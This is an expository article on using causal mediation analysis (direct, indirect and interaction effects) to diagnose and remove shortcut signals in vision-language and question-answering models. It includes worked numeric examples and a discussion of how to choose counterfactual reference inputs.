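# Splitting a model's total effect into direct and indirect paths to remove shortcut signals

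## Shortcuts in learned models and the idea of splitting an effect by path

Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of a cause among the paths it travels. Statisticians developed it for questions about people, such as whether a drug helps patients directly or by changing their habits. Since about 2020, machine-learning researchers have applied it to trained models, often to find and remove the influence of signals the models should not use.

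In visual question answering, a model answers a written question about a photograph. Shown a picture of green bananas and asked "What color are the bananas?", a model may answer "yellow" even if its vision is adequate. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) reports that in one dataset, 80% of the training answers about the colour of bananas were "yellow", while most of the test answers were "green". A model can get most of those training questions right by linking the words "what", "color" and "bananas" to "yellow". Learning to find the bananas in the picture and identify their colour is harder and adds little accuracy on that training data.

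Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, described this kind of failure in general terms. A shortcut is a signal that the model uses in place of the intended evidence, and that predicts the right answer in the training data but not when the data change. Their examples include image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss cows on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The detector had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

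### Why ordinary test accuracy hides a shortcut

Developers usually shuffle their data, train on one part and test on the rest. Both parts then contain the same regularities, so a shortcut that works in training also works in the test. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. A network can solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. All three work on new images made the same way, so testing on those images doesn't reveal which one the network uses. When they moved the shapes to other corners, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position.

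A test of this sort, whose data differ in a known way from the training data, is an out-of-distribution test. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, made one for visual question answering by rearranging existing data. They grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same correct answer, then put each whole group into either training or testing. If "What color is the …?" questions with the answer "white" went into training, the test questions with that opening had other answers. Both sets used the same kind of photographs. A widely used model of the time, the Stacked Attention Network, scored 52.02% on the ordinary split and 24.96% on the rearranged one. A model given no photographs scored 43.01% on the ordinary split, so the Stacked Attention Network's use of images had added only nine points there.

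Models now largely avoid the banana failure. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured everyday objects (a blue strawberry, for example) and asked three models what colour "this" object was. All three were right more than 80% of the time, and their errors were usually near misses, such as gold for orange. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026), five small open models scored at least 86% on the same kind of question.

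*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tests counting with 554 pairs of images in which the second image has an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Of the models' wrong answers on altered images, 77% gave the usual count, which is hard to explain by poor counting alone. Sonnet 5 had the best score on normal images, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones, well below two open models that it had beaten on the normal set. Reasoning was mostly switched off in these tests, but switching it on in four models added only 3.8 points. An earlier test with a different design, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), found that five models averaged 100% on familiar images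 and 17.05% on altered ones. Because the two tests use different images, comparing their averages doesn't show whether models improved between the years.

Other results point the same way, with some qualifications. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 scored 78.3% on original images and 46.7% on altered ones, though the prompts brought up the usual answer before asking the question, which makes the test harsher than everyday use. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on questions from six benchmarks without the images or videos, and the models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a model used the picture, although this result does not prove that a model disregards a picture when it has one.

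### Paths, mediators and counterfactuals

If accuracy cannot separate the intended route to an answer from the shortcut, some other description of the model has to. A causal graph is one such description: a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, drew a graph for the banana question with four points, namely the question, the image, the knowledge that the model extracts from both together, and the answer. One arrow runs straight from question to answer. This is a direct path, and along it the words about bananas favour "yellow" whatever the photograph contains. A longer path runs from the question and the image into the combined knowledge, and from there to the answer. The combined knowledge is a mediator, meaning a variable on the path between input and output that passes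 an effect along. (The graph also has an arrow from the image alone to the answer.)

For an arbitrary network, such a graph is only a hypothesis. Niu and colleagues avoided this problem by building a model to fit their graph. One branch receives only the question, one receives only the image, and one receives both, and a final step combines the branches' scores. Large vision-language models generally process words and images together in the same layers and have no question-only branch, so applying the graph to them requires an extra assumption.

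The graph lets us ask what happens when part of it changes. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, for example by replacing the photograph with a blank. A counterfactual asks what the output would have been for this same case if something had been different. For the bananas, Niu and colleagues use the answer the model would give if it had received the question but not the image, and had not extracted any combined knowledge. No ordinary run of the model produces that state, because the direct path carries the real question while the mediator holds the value it would have had with no input at all. What should stand in for "no input" is a contested choice.

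The comparison uses logits, the raw scores a model gives each answer before converting them into probabilities. In an invented example, "yellow" has a logit of 6 and "green" has 5 when all paths are active, so the model answers "yellow". When only the question's direct path is active, "yellow" has 4 and "green" has 1. Subtracting these scores from the first pair leaves 2 for "yellow" and 4 for "green", so the corrected answer is "green".

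Niu and colleagues object to discarding the question-only scores or training the model to disregard the wording, because the wording is also useful. The phrase "what color" narrows the possible answers to colours, which they call good language context, while the association between bananas and yellow is bad language bias. They want to keep the context and remove the bias. Their subtraction might achieve this because it leaves the question in place on the path through the mediator. But the graph cannot guarantee that the direct path holds only the bias, because that depends on what each branch happened to learn in training.

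It also matters which path the shortcut takes. In the counting tests, Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the animal's name in the question with a generic word ("parrot" became "animal"), and the results hardly changed. Blurring everything in the picture except the parts to be counted, which makes the animal harder to recognise, raised accuracy on altered images by 4.3 points. So the shortcut seems to start at least partly from the image, when the model recognises something familiar. Subtracting the direct effect of the question, the remedy for the bananas, would target the wrong path.

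### Causes in the world and causes of an output

Mediation analysis is difficult when its subjects are people. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may alter how well the drug works. Suppose the manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still be effective if it no longer caused headaches. It needs the drug's effect on each patient when that patient takes only as much aspirin as he or she would have taken untreated. To measure this directly, an experimenter would have to observe the same patients both with and without treatment. Randomising patients into two groups does not help, because nobody can tell how much aspirin a treated patient would have taken without the drug. *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014) notes that there is "no way to rerun history".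 Researchers must therefore rely on assumptions they cannot test, typically that no hidden factor influences both the mediator (here, aspirin) and the outcome.

Because a trained model is a function, an analyst can run it on the same question with and without the photograph and observe both outcomes for the same case. The analyst can also store the mediator's value from one run and insert it into the other. Hidden common causes are much less of a concern, since the analyst controls every input and, with access to the model's internals, can record every intermediate value.

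Lietzow and colleagues ran an experiment on models that has no counterpart for a patient or an employer. They looked for the attention heads, small components that move information between positions in the input, that matter when a model is shown a blue strawberry but asked what colour strawberries usually are. They found that between 2.5% and 4.8% of the heads were important. Switching off the ones that promoted an answer changed it from the usual colour to the visible one in 68–96% of cases. When the question was about the strawberry in the picture, the same operation changed only 0.8–7.5% of answers.

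The advantage has limits. Users can access many commercial models only through their inputs and outputs, so they cannot insert a stored value partway through the computation. A spliced run may also put the network in a state that never occurred in training, and its behaviour there could be a poor guide to its behaviour on real inputs. Finally, the results apply only to the model. An experiment on the banana model can establish that the word "bananas" raised the score of "yellow", but not why bananas are yellow or why people photograph the yellow ones.

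### From hiring cases to neural networks

The idea of separating paths is about a century old. In his 2014 account, Pearl traces it from Sewall Wright's path analysis of the 1920s and 1930s, through later work in the social sciences, to a regression procedure that Reuben Baron and David Kenny published in 1986. These methods assumed linear relations, so one could multiply the strengths of the links along each path and add the results to get the total effect. This doesn't work when causes interact. If recovery requires both the drug and the aspirin, the drug appears useless when aspirin is held at zero and effective when it is held high. Neural networks contain many such interactions.

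In 1992 the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland used counterfactuals, which do not require linearity, to analyse direct and indirect effects. They also pointed out that an experiment to measure these effects would have to test the same people twice. According to Pearl, researchers therefore neglected such effects for nine years, believing they had no empirical content. Pearl's 2001 paper revived them by defining them generally and stating conditions under which researchers could still estimate them from data.

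Its best-known example is sex discrimination in hiring. An applicant's sex may affect the decision directly, through the employer's prejudice, or indirectly, through qualifications, if men and women have had unequal chances to acquire them. Only the direct path is at issue in court. Pearl quotes a 1996 US appeals court ruling that the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same". His definition of the direct effect closely follows that test. It is the effect of changing the applicant's sex while keeping the qualifications at the value they had before the change. A government that can fund only one remedy would also want to know which path accounts for more of the disparity, because making hiring decisions blind to sex removes the direct path, whereas reforming education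 acts on the path through qualifications.

The banana model has much the same structure. The question corresponds to the applicant's sex, its direct path to the answer corresponds to the prejudice, and the knowledge drawn from the question and image together corresponds to the qualifications.

Machine-learning researchers have used the method for both diagnosis and correction. In 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues treated components inside language models as mediators to find those responsible for gender bias (cited in Dobriban, 2025, *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*). The same year, Niu and colleagues tried to correct a model by subtracting the question's direct effect from its scores at test time. Later researchers moved the correction into training by penalizing the unwanted path or rewarding the intended one. Correction is more demanding than diagnosis, and Dobriban judged in 2025 that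 there were not yet fully rigorous ways to intervene on a mediator once it had been found.

It is an open question whether subtracting or penalising the shortcut's path makes a model rely on the intended evidence. A better score on an out-of-distribution test does not settle it. Agrawal and colleagues designed their rearranged test so that the common training answers are mostly wrong. A method could therefore score higher just by making those answers less likely, without using any more information from the photograph.

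## The arithmetic of total, direct, indirect and interaction effects

The correction in the banana example used two runs of the model, one with every path active and one with only the question's direct path active. Two runs are enough to correct the answer, but an analyst needs four to see what the subtraction removed and what it left in place.

### Four outputs

Let x be the real input and x* the reference input, a "no treatment" value such as a blank. The mediator takes the value M(x) when the model receives x, and M(x*) when it receives x*. The output Y is a single number, here the logit of one answer. The input affects the output both directly and through the mediator, and the analyst can set each route to its real or reference value, which gives four outputs.

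For the bananas, x is the question together with the photograph, and x* is neither. As before, the direct path carries the question, and the mediator is the combined knowledge. (To keep the arithmetic short, this leaves out the arrow from the image alone to the answer.) Here is a fuller set of invented scores:

| What is real | Output | "yellow" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and mediator | Y(x, M(x)) | 4.0 | 3.5 |
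| Question only | Y(x, M(x*)) | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Mediator only | Y(x*, M(x)) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Neither | Y(x*, M(x*)) | 0 | 0 |

The top row is an ordinary run and the bottom row is a run on blanks. The two middle rows are mixtures, in which the model behaves as if it had received two inputs at once. Holding a mediator constant blocks the path through it and so isolates the direct effect. But a direct path has no mediator to hold constant, so this method cannot isolate the indirect effect, and by Pearl's account, indirect effects had therefore seemed to have no operational meaning. In 2001 Pearl solved this problem with mixtures like those in the middle rows, giving the input one value on the direct path and another on the path to the mediator.

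### Three parts of the total effect

The total effect (TE) is the whole change in output when the real input replaces the reference:

TE = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*))

The natural direct effect (NDE) is the change along the direct path while the mediator stays at its reference value. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the change through the mediator while the direct path stays at its reference value:

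NDE = Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x*))

PIE = Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*))

One might expect these two to add up to the total. For "yellow" they come to 3.0 + 0.5 = 3.5, which is 0.5 short of the total effect of 4.0. For "green" they come to 2.5, a full point short. The missing part appears only when both paths carry the real input, and it is the mediated interactive effect (MIE). Subtracting NDE and PIE from TE and rearranging gives

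MIE = [Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*))] − [Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*))]

The first bracket is what the real mediator adds to the score when the question is present, and the second is what it adds when the question is absent. If the mediator adds the same amount either way, the two paths do not interact. Gao, Li and Luo (2020) point out in *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* that this difference of differences has the form of an ordinary interaction term in a regression. In a linear model with two yes-or-no causes, it equals the coefficient on their product.

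By definition, then, TE = NDE + PIE + MIE. This is the three-way split that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele introduced. Older accounts use only two parts, and they have to put the interaction somewhere. Adding it to the indirect side gives the total indirect effect (TIE), and adding it to the direct side gives the total direct effect (TDE):

TIE = TE − NDE = PIE + MIE = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*))

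TDE = TE − PIE = NDE + MIE = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x))

| Effect | "yellow" | "green" | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TE | 4.0 | 3.5 | yellow |
| NDE | 3.0 | 1.0 | yellow |
| PIE | 0.5 | 1.5 | green |
| MIE | 0.5 | 1.0 | green |
| TIE | 1.0 | 2.5 | green |
| TDE | 3.5 | 2.0 | yellow |

Without any correction, the model favors "yellow" by half a point, and three of the four points for that answer come from the question's direct path. Ranking the answers by TIE or by PIE puts "green" first. TIE takes less computation than the table suggests, because the output with neither input real cancels out. It requires only two runs, and equals the output of the ordinary run minus the output of a run with the question real and the mediator at its reference value.

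The interaction can be the entire effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins and then works with them to attack the disease. The drug does nothing without the activated proteins, so NDE is zero, and the activated proteins do nothing without the drug, so PIE is also zero. Together they cure the patient, so the whole recovery is MIE. Subtracting NDE from the total effect therefore leaves it unchanged, while subtracting TDE leaves zero, even though both quantities are called the "direct effect".

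### The four-way split

VanderWeele later divided the natural direct effect in two. Gao, Li and Luo (2020), in *Decomposition of the Total Effect for Two Mediators*, write out the result for a mediator of any kind. The analyst picks a fixed level m* for the mediator, which need not equal M(x*). The controlled direct effect is the change along the direct path with the mediator held at that level:

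CDE(m*) = Y(x, m*) − Y(x*, m*)

The reference interaction, INTref(m*), is the natural direct effect minus the controlled direct effect, NDE − CDE(m*). It measures how much the direct effect changes when the mediator moves from the chosen level m* to the level it would have under the reference input. The total effect then has four parts: TE = CDE(m*) + INTref(m*) + PIE + MIE.

In medicine, the controlled effect applies when a doctor prescribes a dose, and the natural effect applies when people keep to their habits. The drug discussed earlier works only alongside aspirin, and the patient in Pearl's example takes aspirin only when treated. The natural direct effect is zero because it is evaluated at the patient's pre-treatment aspirin dose, which is zero. If a doctor prescribes aspirin with or without the drug, the controlled direct effect at that dose is positive. The reference interaction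 is then negative and exactly cancels the controlled direct effect.

For a neural network, m* could be a row of zeros that a researcher writes into the mediator, whereas M(x*) is the value the network computes for the mediator when it receives a blank input. Suppose the question adds 3.0 to the score for "yellow" with the mediator at M(x*), but only 2.0 with the mediator at zeros. The natural direct effect is then 3.0, the controlled direct effect is 2.0, and the reference interaction is the difference, 1.0. A researcher who mistakes the controlled effect for the natural one and subtracts 2.0 will leave 1.0 of the question's direct influence in the score. Setting m* equal to M(x*) makes the reference interaction zero, as Gao and colleagues note, and the three-way split is then enough.

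In the banana model, Niu and colleagues replace the combined branch's score with one learned constant, the same for every answer, instead of running the branch on blank inputs. They assume that a model with no input would guess at random. They therefore subtract a controlled direct effect at that constant, which equals the natural direct effect only if the branch would give every answer that score when it had no input.

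### When the paths simply add

Suppose the output is a sum, Y(x, M) = D(x) + I(M), with one term for the direct path and one for the mediator. D(x) then appears on both sides of the subtraction in TIE and cancels, which leaves I(M(x)) − I(M(x*)). PIE has the same value, so MIE is zero. In the banana example, adding the single-path scores would give "yellow" 3.5 instead of 4.0 and "green" 2.5 instead of 3.5. TIE and PIE would both be 0.5 for "yellow" and 1.5 for "green".

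A much cruder remedy is to delete the question-only branch after training and rank the answers by the remaining score, I(M(x)). TIE differs from that score only by I(M(x*)), the mediator's contribution under the reference input. If this contribution is the same for every answer, the two methods rank the answers identically, and the counterfactual run, the stored mediator value and the subtraction are unnecessary. So with a neutral reference, any advantage that subtraction has over deletion must come from interaction between the paths.

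Whether the paths interact also depends on the scale of the output. If "yellow" and "green" are the only possible answers, the additive logits just given yield a probability for "yellow" of 0.73 with both paths real, 0.88 with only the question real, 0.27 with only the mediator real and 0.50 with neither. Its MIE is then 0.73 − 0.88 − 0.27 + 0.50 = 0.08, although it was zero on the logit scale. Using log-probabilities instead of logits doesn't change the ranking of answers, because it shifts every answer's logit by the same amount within a run. A nonlinear transformation applied to each answer's score separately can change the ranking.

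### What interaction does to a ranking

Two ways of combining the branches show the effects of such nonlinearity. RUBi, the model of Cadene and colleagues, uses the question as a gate. Let z_k be the combined branch's score for an answer, z_q the question-only score, and σ the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. RUBi trains on the product z_k · σ(z_q). For testing, it drops the question branch and ranks answers by z_k alone.

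Niu and colleagues showed that ranking by z_k amounts to ranking by PIE. Let a constant c stand for the reference value of each branch. Then

PIE = (z_k − c) · σ(c)

TIE = (z_k − c) · σ(z_q)

In PIE, c and σ(c) are the same for every answer, so only z_k affects the order of the answers. In TIE, the question's score still multiplies the result. Subtracting PIE from TIE gives MIE = (z_k − c) · (σ(z_q) − σ(c)), a product of two changes, one for each path. The direct effect is c · (σ(z_q) − σ(c)). If c were zero, the direct effect would be zero for every answer, and subtracting it from the total effect would change nothing, even though the question would still scale every score.

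In an invented example, the combined branch scores "yellow" 2 and "green" 3, and the question's gate is 0.9 for "yellow" and 0.3 for "green". The trained model multiplies each score by its gate, getting 1.8 for "yellow" and 0.9 for "green", so it answers "yellow". PIE picks "green" for any value of c, but TIE does so only when c is above 1.5. At c = 1, TIE is 0.9 for "yellow" and 0.6 for "green". The shortcut remains after the subtraction because it enters through the interaction.

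In another of their designs, Niu and colleagues add the branches' scores and then take the logarithm of the sigmoid of the sum. The result is not additive, because the log-sigmoid curve is steep for low sums and almost flat for high ones. An answer that the question strongly supports therefore gains little from the mediator. Suppose the combined branch gives "yellow" and "green" the same score of 1, the question-only branch gives "yellow" 2 and "green" 0, and the reference value is 0. PIE is 0.38 for both answers, which is reasonable because the combined branch has no preference. TIE is 0.08 for "yellow" and 0.38 for "green", so "green" is chosen although nothing drawn from the photograph favours it. On a rearranged test, that tendency would raise accuracy without any better use of the image.

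### Which path carries the shortcut

The same arithmetic applies to tasks where the direct path should be kept. A captioning model describes a photograph one word at a time. Each new word depends directly on the photograph and also on the words already written, which depend on the photograph too. Those earlier words are the mediator and the source of the shortcut, since "a man riding a" makes "horse" likely whatever the photograph shows.

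Suppose a picture shows a man on a camel, and take the four scores of the banana example with the paths exchanged, so that the image is the direct path and the words are the indirect one. With both paths real, "horse" scores 4.0 and "camel" 3.5, so the model writes "horse". The words alone give them 3.0 and 1.0, and the image alone gives them 0.5 and 1.5. NDE is 0.5 for "horse" and 1.5 for "camel", and TDE is 1.0 and 2.5, so using either would correct the caption to "camel". Subtracting the *direct* effect, as in the banana example, would leave PIE or TIE and increase the lead of "horse" over "camel".

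| Task | Direct path | Mediator | Path with the shortcut | Effect to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Question to answer | Knowledge from question and image together | Direct | TIE (subtract NDE) or PIE (subtract TDE) |
| Captioning | Image to next word | Words written so far | Through the mediator | TDE (subtract PIE) or NDE (subtract TIE) |

In captioning, TDE is easier to use than NDE. TDE keeps the words written so far and compares the next-word scores with the photograph to those with a blank. NDE would need the words the model would have written if it had seen a blank from the start, and those words might lead to a point where neither "horse" nor "camel" makes sense.

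The table is based on the assumption that the shortcut acts along only one path, which the definitions don't guarantee. The combined branch of the banana model also receives the question and can recognise a banana in the photograph, so it may learn on its own that bananas are yellow. If the mediator alone gave "yellow" 2.0 rather than 0.5, choosing the answer by PIE would give "yellow", and removing the question's direct effect more thoroughly would not help. The counting errors that Alzahrani and colleagues traced partly to the image suggest that this is a practical problem.

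### Who gets the interaction

Each row of the table lists two effects that could be kept, which differ only by MIE. For question answering, Niu and colleagues argue for keeping TIE. Both TIE and PIE measure how much the visual knowledge adds to an answer's score, TIE with the question present and PIE with it blocked. TIE therefore preserves the useful context that the question supplies.

A third answer to the banana question shows how this can matter. Suppose the mediator alone gives "fruit" a score of 2.0, because the photograph plainly shows some. The question alone gives it 0, and with both real it has 0.8, since "what color" counts against anything that isn't a colour. Its PIE is 2.0, which beats the 1.5 of "green", so ranking by PIE produces an answer of the wrong kind. Its TIE is only 0.8, well below the 2.5 of "green". The interaction is −1.2, and it contains just the knowledge that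 one would want to keep. (A negative part also means that the parts are not shares of a whole, so a statement such as "60% of the effect is indirect" can mislead.)

But in the RUBi example, the interaction term reintroduced "yellow". The term contains both useful context and bias, which can't be separated algebraically.

The interaction (MIE) needs both paths, so we can't assign it to either path just because it vanishes when that path has no influence. It vanishes if the input stops changing the mediator, which is a general argument for counting it as indirect, but it also vanishes if the direct path has no influence. Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect*, apply a test of this sort to measures of mediation. Any indirect effect should be zero if, for every individual, either the input leaves the mediator unchanged or the mediator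 leaves the outcome unchanged. TIE, which includes the interaction, passes this test, but so does PIE, which excludes it. TDE, which also includes the interaction, passes the corresponding test for direct effects.

Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis*, show that the usual assignment can be arbitrary. In their example, smoking raises blood pressure, and the severity of heart disease is the product of the two. Going from 0 to 1 unit of cigarettes, NDE is zero and TIE is the entire effect, so smoking appears to do its damage through blood pressure. Going from 1 to 0, NDE is the entire effect and TIE is zero, so quitting appears to help without any contribution from blood pressure. Only the starting point differs between the two cases, and exchanging x and x* turns NDE into TDE with the sign reversed. For "yellow", adding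 the question to a blank raises the score by 3.0 points, while removing it from the full input lowers the score by 3.5.

This asymmetry was already implicit in Pearl's theorem that the total effect of a change equals its natural direct effect minus the pure indirect effect of the reverse change. In a linear system without interaction, reversing the change only flips the sign of the indirect effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

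Kawakami and Tian propose dividing the interaction between the two paths. One of their measures averages the results from the two directions, which gives each path half of MIE. The indirect effect would then be 0.75 for "yellow" and 2.0 for "green". For inputs that vary continuously, another measure adds up tiny direct and indirect steps from x* to x. Both measures treat the two directions of change alike, but they can disagree, so fairness between the paths doesn't determine a single answer either. For example, when severity is blood pressure times the *square* of cigarettes smoked, averaging assigns half the effect of the first unit to the direct path, while the step-by-step measure assigns two-thirds.

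It seems better to choose an effect according to what the researchers want to learn, as *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) argues. TIE suits researchers who want to know what the photograph contributes to a model that already has the question. PIE suits those who suspect that the question's wording biases everything it influences, and who accept that some answers may be of the wrong kind. Researchers can also report the interaction separately. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, complain that statisticians often treat it as a nuisance when it can be informative in itself. For a trained model, this needs no further runs once TIE and PIE are known, because MIE is TIE minus PIE. MIE also identifies the cases in which the choice between TIE and PIE decides the result.

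### Two meanings of "natural indirect effect"

The literature uses the name "natural indirect effect" for two different quantities. Pearl's 2001 paper uses it for PIE, as do Niu and colleagues and Kawakami and Tian, while Chen and Lin use it for TIE. Gao and colleagues derive both two-way splits and label each as a natural direct effect plus a natural indirect effect, so "natural direct effect" also has two meanings in their paper. Without a stated definition, a reader could not tell whether "the natural indirect effect of green" was 1.5 or 2.5.

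*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the ambiguity by using "pure" and "total" for both natural direct and natural indirect effects. Where an author doesn't use these labels, the formula shows which indirect effect is meant. It is PIE if both terms hold the direct input at x*, and TIE if both hold it at x. If an equation adds a natural direct and a natural indirect effect to get the total, the author has either included the interaction in one of the two terms or assumed that there is none.

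## What counts as a counterfactual input, and when the effect is defined

Every effect in the arithmetic above is measured relative to a reference input x*, which we assumed existed when we made up the scores. With patients, the reference is usually easy to choose because people can go without a drug. But a network always needs numbers as input, so "no photograph" has to be a particular array of numbers, and different arrays give different effects.

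### Ways of building the reference

Researchers use the reference to replace the input (with a blank picture, for example), activations in the middle of the network (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), or a branch's scores at the end.

| Reference | What it removes | What it leaves | How it can depart from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned constant in place of a score | The branch's preferences among answers | The other branches | The final step may never have met such a score |
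| Average feature | Whatever varies between examples | Whatever the examples share | The average may match no real example |
| Mask (blank picture or mask token) | The covered content | Its position, and the fact that something is missing | Many models never saw masks in training |
| Noise | Fine detail, then coarser detail as the level rises | Whatever survives at that level | Real photographs don't look like static |
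| Inpainted or edited content | One object or property | The rest of the scene | Visible seams and odd combinations |
| Deleted text | The chosen words | The other words, which may hint at the missing ones | Fragments that nobody would write |
| Stored activation from another input | Whatever differs between the two inputs | Whatever they share | Each value is natural, but the combination may not be |

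*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that averages and stored activations delete only the information that varies across the examples they come from. Whatever the real run and the reference run share then cancels in the subtraction, so the choice of examples determines which effects are attributed to the photograph. Suppose the combined branch has itself learned that bananas are yellow. If the average covers photographs of all kinds, only the real run contains bananas, and their support for "yellow" stays in the corrected score. If it covers only photographs of bananas, both runs contain that support, and most of it cancels. The effect attributed to the photograph then reflects how these bananas differ from typical ones.

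An average activation can also be one that no input produces. Suppose an activation is −1 for half the examples and +1 for the other half, and the next layer squares it. The average activation is 0, so the next layer outputs 0, although it outputs 1 for every real example. Inserting stored activations one at a time and averaging the outputs gives 1. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this difference and calls stored activations "probably the most principled" choice, because each one occurs naturally.

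Zeros and noise are cruder. The zero point of an activation is arbitrary, and some activations do structural work. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), the researchers leave the marker at the start of a text untouched even when they overwrite everything else with zeros. Parts of the network may read from that marker when nothing else in the text gives a strong signal, and it is the same for every input, so it holds no information to remove. With noise, the trouble is the dose. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that results are highly sensitive to the noise level, and nothing in the definition of a direct effect says what the level should be. (Some methods for large vision-language models use a noised photograph as the reference.)

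*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compares ways of removing words from text by how much accuracy the model keeps. On sentences from film reviews, the language model BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower when zeros replaced the words than when a mask token did. Mask tokens were common in BERT's original training. For a related model, RoBERTa, deleting words lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than hiding them from the model's attention. These gaps come from how the words were removed rather than from the information lost. Training the models on such incomplete inputs made those inputs much less unfamiliar, whichever removal method the researchers used. But this training also produces a different model, so a developer who wants to correct an existing model would end up correcting a new one instead.

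Edited photographs are more selective. Recolouring a strawberry, as Golovanevsky and colleagues did, changes only its colour, so a comparison with the original isolates the effect of colour. Replacing bananas with table top removes the object but leaves the fruit bowl, which may suggest bananas by itself. The editing software's estimate of what was behind the bananas also becomes part of the reference.

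Using a related input as the counterfactual keeps the replacement activation close to the original. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of models that turn data into formulas, includes a method that replaces the activation for a symbol such as "sin" with the activation for a closely related one. The researchers defined which operators could replace which, so the choice of replacement depends on their judgement of which operators are similar.

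Even a natural activation can produce an unnatural state when combined with activations from a different input. If two features normally rise and fall together, replacing only one with its value from another example can create a pair of values that never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that replaced activations often leave the network's natural range, across a wide variety of methods. In its constructed examples, the replacement activated hidden pathways, but the output still matched the researcher's hypothesis.

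*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) separates harmless departures of this kind, which lie in directions that later layers ignore, from "pernicious" ones, which produce the expected output through a mechanism the model never otherwise uses. In a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions produce the expected output through the model's usual mechanism. Pernicious departures would be a particular problem for shortcut removal, because the subtracted score would include behaviour that plays no part when the model answers normally.

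### How much the choice matters

Niu and colleagues tested three references on VQA-CP v2, the rearranged test of Agrawal and colleagues. All three replace branch scores with constants. The first uses the same learned constant for every answer, the second uses constants that follow the answers' frequencies in the training data, and the third learns a separate, unrestricted constant for each answer. "Sum" and "product" are two ways of fusing the branches. Sum is the log-sigmoid of added scores from the previous section, and product multiplies the branches' sigmoids before taking a logarithm.

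| Reference | Accuracy, sum | Accuracy, product |
|---|---|---|
| One constant for all answers | 55.05% | 51.27% |
| Training frequencies | 38.06% | 46.29% |
| Free constant for each answer | 27.52% | 31.27% |
| Untreated baseline | 38.46% | 38.46% |

In the sum design, changing the reference turns a gain of almost 17 points over the baseline into a loss of almost 11. The loss that trains the branches doesn't use the constants, so the reference alone explains the spread, apart from random variation between training runs. Most of the gap between the uniform constant and the training frequencies comes from yes-or-no questions, where they score 90.61% and 41.43% respectively. On the mixed category that includes colours, they are only three points apart. On counting questions, the best and worst references overall switch order, with the free constants scoring 37.88% and the uniform constant 21.50%.

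To explain why the free constants do so badly, Niu and colleagues suggest only that a uniform constant gives a "safe estimation" of the direct effect. A more specific explanation may be that they fit the constants by making the distribution of answers in the reference run resemble the full model's distribution. One shared constant can do little more than sharpen or flatten the distribution of answers based on the question, while separate constants can also copy which answers the full model tends to give. Subtraction would then remove support that came from photographs.

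The size of the shared constant can also change which answer wins. Suppose the question-only branch gives "yellow" 3 and "green" 1, while the combined branch gives them 1 and 1.5. In the sum design with a constant of 0, the corrected scores are 0.03 for "yellow" and 0.23 for "green", so "green" wins. With a constant of 5, the scores are −0.02 and −0.08, so "yellow" wins, because the reference scores for the two answers are nearly equal on the flat part of the curve.

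Niu and colleagues argue that a very small constant fails in the same way, but their limit seems wrong. At low values the curve is almost a straight line with a slope of 1, so the question's two-point preference for "yellow" remains in the reference run. Subtraction then overcorrects by taking two points more from "yellow" than from "green", although "yellow" led by only 0.06 in the full run.

### Is there a correct "no information"?

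Niu and colleagues justify the uniform constant partly by arguing that people who know nothing about a question, not even its topic, make a wild guess. That is true of someone who has never seen the data, but someone who had answered thousands of these questions and couldn't see the current one would guess "yes" or another common answer. The answer frequencies in the training data represent that second state better. Both are reasonable ways to represent ignorance, but the choice between them changes accuracy by 17 points.

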